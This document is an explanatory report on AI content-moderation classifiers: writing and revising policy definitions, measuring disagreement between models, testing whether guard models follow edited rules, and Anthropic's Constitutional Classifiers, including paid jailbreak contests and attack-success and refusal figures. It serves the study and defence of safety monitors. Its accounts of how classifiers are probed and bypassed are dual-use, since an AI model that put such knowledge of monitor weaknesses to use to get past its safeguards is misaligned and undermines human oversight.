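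In early tests, OpenAI got the best results with policies of 400 to 600 tokens, although the model still gave reasonable output with about 10,000. Very short policies lack detail, and overly long ones can confuse the model. Putting several policies into one prompt also reduces accuracy somewhat, so OpenAI suggests compressing each to 300–600 tokens. The employer's definition is roughly in this range. However, the guide gives no figures from the tests, and its own sample policy on dangerous challenges for teenagers is well over 600 tokens.

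Cisco's text is much longer still, at 300 lines. The smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss-safeguard models still applied Cisco's definitions about as consistently as much larger models did in most of Berlin and Swanda's comparisons. Berlin and Swanda did not test which parts of the long definitions helped, so the employer should probably start with a short definition and add a ruling whenever a real case requires one.

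Wording can change verdicts even when the meaning stays the same. Palla and colleagues at Spotify had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judge 2,115 playlist requests, which moderators had already labelled, using a policy rewritten in several styles. The model was most accurate with a version that had bullet points and sections, and least accurate with a wordy one. Its accuracy was almost the same with a concise version (0.7897) as with one that had altered punctuation (0.7890), but its verdicts on some requests differed between the two. Adding facts and examples to the policy raised accuracy on average, though the gain varied by category.

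An operator that tidies the prompt's layout while adding an exclusion therefore can't know which change altered a verdict. Palla and colleagues recommend logging every change to the prompt and the reason for it.

### Finding gaps by comparing models

No writer can foresee every case that a definition leaves open. Berlin and Swanda look for such cases by giving the same definition to language models from different companies and collecting the conversations on which their verdicts differ. An AI coding agent traces each disagreement to a section of the definition and drafts an edit. A person accepts, changes or rejects the edit, and the models then judge the same conversations again. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) presents Binocular Labeling, another method for writing policies that produce unambiguous labels.

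In May 2026 Berlin and Swanda published a test of how much a detailed definition reduces disagreement. For each of three categories (harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime), they took 200 WildChat conversations that Cisco's existing system had flagged as possible violations and 1,000 that looked harmless. Six models classified each conversation twice, once with a one-paragraph definition and once with the full definition. Violations are much rarer in real traffic than in this sample, so the researchers reweighted the results to match production rates (0.88% for harassment). The table shows the number of disagreements with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, per 1,000 conversations, about whether the user intended harassment.

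| Model | Paragraph | Full definition |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4 | 5.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 15.3 | 2.8 |

The drop from 22.9 to 0.4 for GPT-5.4 Mini is the largest in the study, and is the "57×" reduction that Berlin and Swanda report in their abstract. For hate speech, a one-paragraph definition already produced little disagreement, and Gemini's figure fell only from 1.5 to 0.4.

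The weighting strongly affects these figures. Each disagreement on one of the 1,000 harmless-looking conversations adds about 1 to the total, while each disagreement on a suspected violation adds 8.8/200, or about 0.04. A total of 0.4 therefore means roughly nine disagreements among the 200 suspected violations and none among the rest. Most of the improvement came from harmless-looking conversations, where the full definition explicitly excludes cases such as fiction without a real target and hostility towards the AI.

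A narrow definition can also produce agreement. If it excluded everything, the models would agree perfectly. Some of the agreement under Cisco's definition is agreement not to flag, because the definition restricts flags to unambiguous cases. Berlin and Swanda mention having as few as 16 positive cases of harassment under it.

Exclusions help only if the model applies them. In 93% of the cases where GPT-5.4 Nano and Opus disagreed, Nano flagged the text and Opus did not. Nano flagged harmful keywords without applying the exclusions that followed, for instance by treating fictional characters as real targets. An employer using a model this small could write a good exemption for complaints and still have the complaint about Karen Holt flagged.

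The study also compared models with people who had read the same full definitions, using 392 requests from HarmBench, a public test set of harmful requests. On non-violent crime, three human annotators disagreed on about 118 requests (30.1%), and three models disagreed on about 33 (8.4%). About 100 of the requests that divided the annotators were similar to "How can I download a copyrighted movie for free?" Cisco's definition lists piracy as a crime, but three of the four annotators didn't flag these requests. Most of the gap may therefore be due to people forgetting or not believing this one part of the definition. On harassment, the gap was much smaller, with people disagreeing on about 17 requests (4.3%) and models on about 15 (3.8%).

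Cisco sells such systems. Outsiders can't repeat the study with the same texts, because Berlin and Swanda have not released their definitions, which contain adversarial examples that attackers could misuse. There is separate evidence, though, that disagreement points to faults in a text. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues examined the specification that OpenAI publishes for how its models should treat users. They generated scenarios in which two values conflict and had three judge models check the replies of five OpenAI models against the specification. All five replies failed in 1.1% of a random sample of scenarios, and in 5.1% of the scenarios where the replies differed strongly. If very different replies all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable reply, and Zhang and colleagues did find contradictory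 principles in such cases. The judges agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa of 0.42), largely because they interpreted the specification's wording differently.

Some disagreements between models remain after every edit to the definition. Under Cisco's full definitions, the three strongest models still disagreed 191 times on the WildChat conversations. In most of the cases that Berlin and Swanda checked by hand, each model cited a different provision that the definition does contain. The instruction for doubtful cases didn't resolve these disagreements because the models differed in their default level of suspicion toward the user.

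### One definition from version 1.0 to version 1.5

Version 1.0 of Cisco's harassment definition, from February 2025, required an identifiable real target, hostile personal intent and sustained targeting, and it excluded political criticism of public figures. Measured against human labels on HarmBench, it missed 65% of the harassment and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the other requests, for an F1 of 0.47.

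It missed 26 requests. Seventeen were for fabricated, defamatory content about named politicians, which the models may have treated as political criticism. Another six had a generic target instead of an identifiable person, as in "bully a child".

These 26 requests did not prompt the edits that followed. Berlin and Swanda kept HarmBench out of the revision process and took their edits from disagreements between models on samples of production traffic. They don't report which edit fixed which missed request, but they describe the main changes:

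- They clarified how the situation in a conversation bears on whether the target is real.
- A threat that somebody quotes in order to report or moderate it does not count as harassing content.
- A user who supplies a threat and wants the model to refine it does have hostile intent.
- Threats that serve phishing or fraud belong under non-violent crime.

The clarification about real targets is the most likely to have helped with requests like "bully a child". None of the four changes obviously covers the politicians. The employer most needs the rulings on quoted and refined threats, since its staff will paste threats into the assistant both to quote them and to refine them.

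Version 1.5 missed 48%, wrongly flagged 1.2% and had an F1 of 0.65. If the earlier version's 26 misses were 65% of the harassing requests, the test had only about 40 such requests. Version 1.5 would then have missed about 19, about seven fewer than before, while wrong flags fell from about six to about four. With counts this small, labeling a few requests differently could noticeably change the measured improvement.

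The labels are also open to dispute. When people called a request harassment and the model did not, this test counted an error under the definition. But in their comparison of people and models, Berlin and Swanda say that annotators who flagged political criticism of public figures had failed to apply the definition. Whether an invented scandal about a politician is harassment depends on where Cisco wants the boundary, and that decision affects the F1 of both versions.

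### When the models agree on the wrong rule

Agreement between models shows at best that a definition is clear. If the employer's definition were "flag every message that names a manager", all six models would wrongly flag the complaint against Karen Holt.

Berlin and Swanda answer that people choose the rule. In their process, a person decides what each category should mean and reviews every edit, and the reviewer of the harassment definition rejected edits that went beyond its scope. This answer is reasonable for edits that reach the reviewer, but when all the models misread a passage in the same way, they don't disagree, so the process never brings the passage to anyone's attention.

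Shared misreadings may be common, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often gave the same answer when both were wrong, and that more accurate models did so more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. These tests have known correct answers, so the rates may differ for moderation, but the results are a good reason not to assume that a unanimous verdict is correct.

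Rewriting a rule to increase agreement can also change the rule. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, took five rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and had a language model revise them. Another model judged each version under 12 different instructions for reading rules, such as reading them narrowly or broadly. The researchers measured the disagreement between the 12 verdicts by their entropy,

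$$H=-\sum_y P(y)\log_2 P(y)$$

where $P(y)$ is the share of readings that lead to verdict $y$. With two possible verdicts, it is 0 if all 12 agree, 0.41 if one differs and 1 if they split evenly. Over 5,000 conversations, the average for the five rules fell from between 0.27 and 0.41 to between 0.02 and 0.10.

One of the original rules required every reply to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The revised rule only forbids replies that promote or condone them. A pancake recipe arguably violates the original rule because it doesn't oppose anything, but it clearly complies with the revised one. The revised rule is surely better for most purposes, but it has a different meaning. Most of the seven human reviewers saw no substantial shift in meaning in the revisions that He and colleagues selected. The researchers still caution that their method "does not guarantee alignment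 with the rulemaker's intent".

Palla and colleagues worry that policy writers will drift towards rules that models can process easily, even where a rule that depends on context would serve people better. The employer could be tempted to choose a rule against insults, for example, because it is much easier to apply than one about the user's purpose. In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue that a written prompt can't guarantee a model's behaviour, partly because the model's developer may have given it instructions that take priority over the operator's. They want models only to assist or supplement human decisions, and people to be able to appeal. Appeals would also help with errors that comparing models can't find, because an employee whose complaint about Karen Holt was blocked will object even if every model gives the same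 verdict.

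## Do classifiers that read a definition follow edits to it?

Suppose the employer gives the new definition of harassment to a classifier that reads definitions, and the classifier still flags the complaint about Karen Holt. The new definition may be badly written, or the classifier may barely use it and still judge by its training examples.

An ordinary test score can hide this. If the operator's definition resembles the one used in training, a classifier that ignores the text gives much the same verdicts as one that applies it. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, built an image test that separates the two. Each of its 265 images comes with seven or eight sets of rules on average, and nearly every image violates some of its sets and complies with others. An existing guard model called GuardReasoner-VL-3B had an F1 of 59% on this test, which looks passable. Song and colleagues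 then paired rule sets that should give the same image opposite verdicts, and counted a pair only if the model got both verdicts right. By that measure it scored 3%. (If half the items in a test are violations, a model that flags everything has an F1 of 67%, and it gets no pair right.)

### Changing only the rule that decides the case

To find out whether a classifier uses its definition, a tester can keep an item fixed and edit only the rule that decides it. The verdict on that item, called the target, should change. The tester also needs controls, items whose verdict should stay the same. For the employer, the complaint about Karen Holt is a target because the new definition exempts reports of a person's conduct. The message threatening to wait at her car is a control because it is harassment under both definitions. If neither verdict changes, the edit has probably had no effect. If both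 change, the edit has made the classifier more lenient in general, which is worse.

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested the simplest edit, which is deleting a rule. They took content that violated one rule in a list and removed only that rule. No other rule prohibited the content, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose language model, changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard-8B, a larger model trained specifically to apply users' rules, did so in only 36%.

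DynaGuard does respond to the list of rules as a whole. When Li and colleagues removed every rule, all three models classified nearly everything as safe, and their F1 fell below 6%. DynaGuard's problem seems to be that it often flags harmful-looking content that no rule covers, as long as the prompt contains some rules.

The deletion test favours models that rarely flag anything, because the right answer is always "safe". Qwen3-4B without reasoning is such a model, with an F1 of only 27% on the full list, so some of its 64% may come from a general tendency to answer "safe". The result with reasoning is more convincing, because the model's F1 with the full list was then 55%, close to DynaGuard's 57%.

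Li and colleagues also gave the models the same rules in different orders, which should make no difference. DynaGuard's accuracy fell by 7.4 points, from 81.7% to 74.2%. Qwen3-4B lost 2.8 points without reasoning and gained 0.4 with it. But DynaGuard gave the same verdict regardless of order more often than Qwen3-4B did without reasoning (87% of the time, compared with 80%).

Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on policies has eroded an ability that general-purpose models retain. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because DynaGuard-8B differs from the Qwen models in size as well as in fine-tuning. Comparing DynaGuard-8B with the model it was fine-tuned from would be more informative. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) provide related evidence from images in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*. They labelled the same images under five policies, from one under which no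 image is unsafe to one that prohibits a picture of a kiss. They report that guard models trained on a single policy did much worse on the others and often lost some of their basic ability to follow instructions.

### A limit of 90 days becomes a limit of 30

Most edits alter a rule instead of deleting it. In *Jev-Guard*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested such edits on their own small classifier without retraining it between edits. The classifier reviews the actions of AI agents (language models that use software tools on a user's behalf). The edits covered five kinds of rule: who may receive data, what an agent may publish, where it may store data, how long it may keep data, and which security work it may do. For each kind, they wrote six targets and six controls.

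The classifier has two output layers, called heads, on top of one shared model. The safety head outputs "safe" or "unsafe". The choice head picks a label from a list, here "compliant" or "violation".

| Correct verdicts | Targets (of 30) | Controls (of 30) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Choice head | 21 | 30 |
| Safety head | 30 | 24 |

The safety head did better than the choice head on targets but worse on controls. Both had trouble with the rule on how long an agent may keep data. When Hu and colleagues cut the limit from 90 days to 30, the choice head still called all six targets compliant. The safety head correctly changed its verdict on all six, but it also flagged as unsafe six actions that kept data for 14 days, which both limits allow.

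The safety head's perfect score on targets is therefore misleading. The targets must involve periods between 30 and 90 days, because the edit would not change the correct verdict for any other period. Under the 90-day limit, the safety head apparently accepted those periods but rejected 14 days, so its verdicts did not come from comparing the period with the limit.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers are small. All six failures on the retention limit come from one edit, so it is safer to read the result as one edit in five going badly wrong than as a 20% failure rate.

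Edits to the list of categories caused more trouble. The choice head gives each label $c$ the score

$$s_c=\gamma\,v\cdot e(c)$$

where $v$ represents the case together with its rules, $e(c)$ is an average of the embeddings of the words in the label, and $\gamma$ is a scaling factor learned in training. This lets an operator add a label without retraining. But the wording of a label affects its score, so renaming a category can change a verdict even if its meaning stays the same. Hu and colleagues tried several edits on 24 actions:

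| Edit to the categories | Correct (of 24) |
|---|---:|
| None | 23 |
| Add a category | 24 |
| Rename | 20 |
| Split one into subcategories | 20 |
| Reverse the order of the list | 18 |
| Merge | 16 |
| Delete one and name a fallback | 12 |

In the splitting test, the classifier mislabelled all four actions that belonged in the new subcategories. For example, reading a file called passwords_0.json should have moved from "Credential access" to the new "Password file access", but the classifier labelled it "Benign workspace action". The overall result looks tolerable only because the split did not affect the other 20 actions. An employer that split harassment into threats and insults would be making the same kind of edit, and would need to check the affected messages separately to see such errors.

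Jev-Guard also arranges its policies in a tree, which the classifier follows from a broad topic down to the policy that applies. Moving one branch or reversing the order of neighbouring branches changed none of 200 test results. Adding an intermediate level reduced correct routes from 190 to 172. All the new errors were in cybersecurity, where correct routes fell from 40 to 22 out of 50.

Even an edit that the classifier follows may not change what the system allows. In Jev-Guard, a separate permission check decides whether the agent may act, and it doesn't read the policies in the tree. An operator who tightens one of those policies will change the diagnosis but not the agent's permissions.

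### Training on the same item under different definitions

The usual remedy is to train the classifier on the same item under several definitions, with a separate label for each. Llama Guard's developers did a simple version of this by deleting categories from some training prompts.

The cross-entropy loss shows why this works. Suppose the training data contain the complaint about Karen Holt twice, once with a definition that makes it harassment and once with a definition that exempts it. A classifier that ignores the definition has to give both copies the same score $p$, so its total loss is

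$$-\ln p-\ln(1-p)$$

The total loss is lowest at $p=0.5$, where it equals 1.39. A classifier that uses the definition can score the copies 0.9 and 0.1, for a total loss of 0.21. Training therefore favours parameters that make the score depend on the definition. With only one of the copies in the data, the classifier could achieve a low loss without using the definition.

In *SingGuard*, Bai, He and colleagues at Ant Group (2026) describe how they produce such data for a guard model that reads text and images. They start with an item and its label under a standard set of rules. They edit a rule by widening or narrowing its scope, adding an exemption, changing the evidence or intent it requires, or changing its priority. They then relabel the item under the edited rule. Before training, they check that the rule and the new label agree, and either discard inconsistent examples or revise the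 rule.

This produces four kinds of example, since safe and unsafe items can each keep their label or switch. The examples that keep their label serve as controls. If every edit in the training data reversed the label, the classifier could learn to reverse its usual verdict whenever a rule looked unfamiliar. Bai and colleagues also vary how the rules are presented, showing the whole list, part of it, a single rule, or several rules merged and reworded, which makes a rule's title and position poor clues to the verdict.

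SingGuard can reason through the rules one by one, but it writes "safe" or "unsafe" first, and the reasoning may then just justify that word. Bai and colleagues therefore use a second stage of training that rewards correct final answers and excludes the first word from the update, to make it easier for the reasoning to reach a different answer.

In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) vary the behaviour as well as the rules. They pair records of what agents did with policies of 1 to 100 rules. In some examples they keep the record and change a permission, a threshold or an exception. In others they keep the policy and change the record, for instance by having the agent refuse an instruction instead of carrying it out. They also reorder and rename rules, which should leave the meaning of the verdict unchanged. For the employer, changing the behaviour would mean keeping the exemption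 for complaints and turning a complaint into a threat, to teach the classifier what the exemption doesn't cover.

The recomputed labels are the weak point of all such data. If a language model misreads an edited rule when it labels an example, the classifier learns the same misreading from that example. Song and colleagues reduce this risk by separating facts from rules. Three models record facts about each image, such as whether it shows nudity and whether the setting is medical, and a majority vote settles disagreements. A program then applies each policy, written as a fixed formula, to those facts. The models can still get a fact wrong, but if the same image gets two different labels, the difference can only come from the policies. People who judged test items without seeing the labels agreed with the labels 88–90% of the time.

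Song and colleagues also train directly on pairs of policies that disagree about an image. If $s_{\text{block}}$ is the model's score for "unsafe" under the policy that blocks the image and $s_{\text{pass}}$ is its score under the one that allows it, the additional loss is

$$L_{\text{pair}}=\max\left(0,\;m-(s_{\text{block}}-s_{\text{pass}})\right)$$

The additional loss is zero once the gap between the scores is at least $m$, a margin set in advance. After the first stage of training, which used randomly ordered rules, the 7-billion-parameter model had an average F1 of 72.9%. Further training on the pairs raised F1 to 76.9% with the additional loss but lowered it to 59.2% without that loss. Training on the right pairs was therefore not enough in this case, although SingGuard and AdaGuard use no such loss.

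### Results on definitions outside the training data

A classifier trained this way might learn to follow definitions in general, or only definitions like those it was trained on. Bai and colleagues tested SingGuard on 2,000 examples with rules added or removed, 500 for each of the four kinds. The table compares SingGuard's slowest and most accurate mode with Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model.

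| Correct verdict under the standard rules → after the edit | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unsafe → unsafe | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Safe → unsafe | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| Safe → safe | 94.4% | 91.6% |
| Unsafe → safe | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Average | 64.7% | 74.2% |

SingGuard beat the general-purpose model only in the two rows where the item violates a newly added rule. The first row is one of these because the edit removes the rule that originally made the item unsafe and adds another that it violates. Where the right verdict was "safe", SingGuard did slightly worse. The employer wants to stop false flags by adding an exemption, which is an unsafe-to-safe edit, so on this evidence it would gain nothing by switching to SingGuard. An operator adding a new prohibition would gain a lot, although SingGuard still missed 43% of the items that changed from safe to unsafe.

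Song and colleagues withheld 12 policies from training. On these, their larger model got both sides of a pair right 70% of the time, compared with 0% for the general-purpose model it started from. The trained model's accuracy over all items was 69.9%, up from 50.7% for the starting model but well below the 86.3% it reached on policies of the kind used in training. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which had no such training, was more accurate on the withheld policies (78.3%) but got both sides of a pair right less often (56%). The withheld policies cover the same seven risk categories as the training policies and have a similar style, so an operator's own policy could differ considerably more from the training data.

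AdaGuard and DynaGuard each did better on the test written by their own developers. On Feng and colleagues' test, their 8-billion-parameter AdaGuard model was right on 89.5% of examples and DynaGuard-8B on 64.1%. On DynaBench, written by DynaGuard's developers, DynaGuard scored 80.1% and AdaGuard 76.8%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 76.1% on the first test and 83.1% on the second. Feng and colleagues say that the DynaBench result does not establish transfer to entirely new policies.

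Even so, AdaGuard's training carried over to some extent. The guard model it started from, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, scored 51.9% on DynaBench and caught only 2% of the violations. It had the policy in its prompt but kept applying the fixed categories it had learned. Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning on Feng and colleagues' data, which raised the score to 74.8%. Reinforcement learning added only about two points (the two measurements differ slightly in method). Feng and colleagues didn't train a version without the edited policies, so it is unknown how much those contributed.

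Li and colleagues' own guard model had a similar mixed result. They gave it a different list of rules with every training example so that it could not memorise one. It was right on 96.9% of a test whose training portion it had learned from, compared with 81.7% for DynaGuard-8B. On a version of DynaBench with shuffled lists and deleted rules, the edits that had exposed DynaGuard's weakness, it led by only 72.2% to 71.8%. (It is about half DynaGuard's size.)

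*UniGuard* (2026) reports that adding policies from one benchmark to a small guard model's training data raised its score on that benchmark's test portion from 64.8 to 70.3. The model gained very little on DynaBench and another outside benchmark.

A classifier's ability to follow an edited definition comes largely from its training data, and it weakens as the definition moves away from the training examples. Before paying for a classifier advertised as able to follow any policy, the employer should ask whether its training included exemptions and whether the developer tested it on policies that were not in the training data.

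If the classifier doesn't follow the exemption, the employer can fine-tune it on complaints from its own workplace, but each complaint should appear with both the old definition and the new one. Training with only the new definition would probably stop the false flags just as well, but the classifier could learn that complaints about managers are acceptable whatever the definition says. A later edit to the definition, for instance to prohibit complaints posted in the team chat to humiliate someone, might then have no effect.

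## What happens when the definition is used to generate the training data?

Constitutional Classifiers, a design from Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, combines a definition change with a training-data change. After the operator edits the definition, the classifier's verdicts stay the same until a language model writes new examples from the edited definition and the operator retrains the classifier on them.

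### From the definition to the classifier

Sharma and colleagues' constitution for chemical weapons is a list of forbidden and permitted classes of content. The forbidden classes cover acquiring, producing and weaponising listed chemicals. The permitted classes include everyday chemistry and unrelated subjects such as gardening advice. They also include subjects that are harmful in other ways, such as phishing and insider trading, because this classifier is only supposed to flag chemical weapons.

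A language model writes user messages for each class and replies to them. Each example is labeled with the class it was written for. Sharma and colleagues use a "helpful-only" model, one not trained to refuse harmful requests, because an ordinary model would decline to write much of the forbidden material. Even this model sometimes refuses, so another model removes the refusals.

Sharma and colleagues then create more examples by translating the existing ones, paraphrasing them, rewriting them in the style of known attacks, and combining these changes. Each new example keeps the original's label. They then add ordinary harmless messages, collected from contractors rather than Anthropic's users, and fine-tune the classifier on everything together.

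The classifier that checks users' messages reads a short, fixed description of its task, but not the constitution. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that editing this description could replace retraining. Martin and Roger fine-tuned a model to flag harmful requests in synthetic conversations, then showed it similar conversations with a new question, "Is the user French?" The model still answered "yes" for the harmful ones, although it had answered the new question correctly before the fine-tuning. Training it afterwards on general instructions largely fixed this.

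### The two versions of January 2025

Sharma and colleagues' prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a paid contest, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets a model to answer nearly all forbidden questions in a field. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so it was far too strict to use.

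The second version used a much longer list of permitted classes, more generated data with more kinds of variation, new thresholds and better training settings. It also used classifiers built from a smaller model to save computation. With these methods and a constitution for the same four kinds of weapon, the refusal rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%. Because so many things changed at once, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the longer list of permitted classes.

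The published results for the second version come from a narrower constitution, which covers only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues tested it on about 10,000 machine-written attacks. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and, according to Anthropic's announcement, 4.4% of the time with them. The researchers apparently chose the classifiers' thresholds using the same attacks, so the true rate may be slightly higher than 4.4%.

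The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. That increase was not statistically significant, but it was much larger near the boundary. Among harmless WildChat conversations about chemistry, the classifiers blocked 3.4% in addition to the 3.6% that the model itself refused. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one academic test and 26% of those in a much harder one. The employer will probably see a similar pattern, with few false flags overall but many among complaints.

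In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a system with these classifiers. Four participants got past all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged during the week-long test, though in normal use it could have updated the constitution and retrained them.

### What the permitted classes contribute

In one test, Sharma and colleagues retrained their classifiers without any synthetic examples of permitted classes but kept the contractors' harmless messages. Including the synthetic examples improved attack detection by over 40%.

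Harmless training examples probably help a classifier catch attacks because they allow a lower threshold for flagging. Sharma and colleagues limited how many harmless messages the system could flag. A classifier trained on few harmless chemistry questions gives many of them high scores, so the threshold has to go up to stay within the limit, and more attacks then score below it.

They next removed the permitted classes one group at a time: harmless chemistry, harmless subjects outside chemistry, and harmful subjects outside chemistry. Performance fell each time, especially for the classifier that checks replies, and no group clearly mattered most. The result for harmful subjects outside chemistry fits another of Martin and Roger's findings. A model they had trained to recognise requests for cyberattacks also began flagging chemical harm and misinformation, which its instructions did not cover.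 An employer's constitution for a harassment classifier should therefore include some other misconduct, such as false expense claims, among its permitted classes.

More training data also made the classifiers substantially better at catching attacks at a given rate of false positives, and more kinds of variation generally helped too. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues looked for harmless subjects that the classifier flagged too often, added them to the permitted classes and retrained, which reduced false positives. The employer wants to do the same with complaints, but the paper gives no figures for the reduction.

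### Constitutional Classifiers++

In January 2026 Cunningham and colleagues presented the next generation, Constitutional Classifiers++. Its training data still come from a constitution, and most of the changes are in how the classifiers work together. The final system first applies a probe, a simple formula that uses the internal values a language model computes while it writes a reply. Running the probe takes almost no extra computation. The system passed about 5.5% of traffic on to a separate classifier and used the two scores together to reach a verdict.

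The table compares this system with the older design and two intermediate ones. A "serious attack" is one that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Added compute (older design = 100) | Serious attacks found per 100,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate classifiers for messages and replies | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
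| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0 and that refusals fell by 87%. The 87% figure may be misleading because it compares the 0.05% in the table with the 0.38 percentage points from January 2025, which came from a different constitution, different thresholds and a small sample. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073%, and the final system's rate is about a third lower than that. The two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one.

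The figure for serious attacks is also uncertain because it is based on one attack in about 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate, testers would have found about four. The reduction in computation is much too large for such doubts to matter. The version published at ICLR in 2026 reports the same refusal rate and the same reduction in computation.

The same method is now available outside Anthropic. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open classifier from the company Astroware AI. Its constitution has 2,940 subcategories, and its training set has about 1.26 million examples. Of these examples, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a forbidden class, and 17% are ordinary requests.

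### One edit, from the text to the new classifier

Suppose the employer's harassment classifier works this way and the employer wants to add "complaints about named managers" to the permitted classes. These words serve as an instruction to the model that writes the examples. The model could reasonably write a complaint that ends in a threat, and the threat would enter the training data labeled "acceptable". A safer wording is "describing or reporting a named manager's conduct, however angrily, without threatening or degrading the manager".

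The employer also needs a matching forbidden class, such as "using a complaint to threaten or humiliate a manager". HaloGuard's developers pair harmful and harmless classes systematically. For every harmful subcategory, they generate harmless examples on the same topic and with much of the same vocabulary, so that only the purpose differs. Their software reports an error if a subcategory has no harmless counterpart.

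The language model then writes examples for both new classes. The employer should also have it rewrite the examples for existing classes that border on them, such as "hostile statements about a colleague", because some of those examples may be complaints. All the new text goes through the same translations and paraphrases as the old, because if only the complaints came in ten languages, the classifier could learn to treat a foreign language as a sign of an acceptable message.

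Most of the other material can stay, including ordinary harmless messages and examples for distant classes such as fiction or spreadsheet help, but someone should still search these for complaints.

The employer then retrains the classifier, preferably starting from a pretrained model with no chat training. Sharma and colleagues got better classifiers from such a model than from one that Anthropic had already trained to be helpful and harmless. They suspect that the harmlessness training had left the second model with a concept of harm that conflicted with the constitution. HaloGuard's smaller model takes 8 hours to retrain and its larger one takes 31, on two H100 graphics processors.

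Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on the scores of a larger classifier. If the employer did the same, it would have to update the larger classifier first, or the probe would learn the old boundary from those scores.

Because retraining can move any verdict, the employer has to test much more than complaints:

- genuine complaints, including angry ones, and threats worded as complaints
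- the other forbidden classes, and harmless messages that resemble them
- every language that the staff use
- the share of ordinary traffic that the classifier flags, which may call for a new threshold
- deliberate attempts to get harassment past the classifier, since the new permitted class gives people a form to imitate

Employees who complain about their managers will keep getting the old classifier's verdicts until the new one passes these tests and replaces it.

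### Old examples with old labels

Editing the constitution does not change the existing training examples. Suppose that under the old constitution the language model wrote 300 complaints about managers as examples of "hostile statements about a colleague". Each exists in ten versions, counting translations and paraphrases, so the training data contain 3,000 complaints labelled "harassment". These remain in the data when the new permitted class adds 5,000 complaints labelled "acceptable" (500 complaints in ten versions each).

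If the classifier can't tell the two groups apart, it has to give them all the same score $p$. With $a$ examples labelled "harassment" and $b$ labelled "acceptable", the total cross-entropy loss is

$$-a\ln p-b\ln(1-p)$$

This is lowest at $p=a/(a+b)$, here 3,000 out of 8,000, or 0.375. The classifier would pass a complaint at a threshold of 0.5 but still flag it at 0.3. It might also separate the groups by some accidental difference, for instance that the older examples are shorter. It would then keep flagging short complaints.

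Deleting the 300 original complaints would lower the score only to 0.35, because 2,700 versions of them would remain. The employer needs a record that connects every version to its original. HaloGuard's data include each example's constitution, subcategory and pair, so its developers can find and regenerate the examples for a single subcategory.

*Narrow Decision Models* (2026), which concerns a classifier for legal communications in Portuguese, describes a stricter arrangement. A program first writes a structured description of each document, listing features such as the deadline and the type of act. Fixed rules derive the labels from this description before the program writes the text. The rules carry a version code. In such a system, an operator that changes a rule can find every label from the old version and recalculate it without rereading the text.

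The employer could record whether each example names a manager, reports conduct or contains a threat. A later edit to the definition that used only these facts would require new labels but no new examples. An edit that depended on something else, such as whether the complaint goes to HR or to the team chat, would require new examples or at least rereading the existing ones.

Outside training examples also bring in older definitions. The labels in public moderation datasets follow the dataset creators' policies, so an employer that adds one of these datasets may bring back the rule it has just removed. HaloGuard's developers use public datasets for style and for difficult examples, and say that the datasets never override the constitution.

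### When the generating model misreads the definition

If a language model misinterprets a class's definition, it can repeat the mistake in every example it writes for that class, and translations and paraphrases copy the mistake into more examples. Generating more data then only trains the classifier further on the same mistake.

Sharma and colleagues had a related problem with examples from automated red teaming, in which a model invents new attacks. These examples improved the classifiers for the four kinds of weapon. But in early experiments for the chemical weapons classifier, the supposedly harmless examples were too similar to the forbidden classes and made the labels noisy, so the researchers left out all the red-teaming examples.

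Refusals cause a different kind of error. HaloGuard's developers searched for them using English keywords, so a refusal in Swahili entered the data as a harmless user message. They now compare the meaning of each translation with a set of typical refusals, which works across languages.

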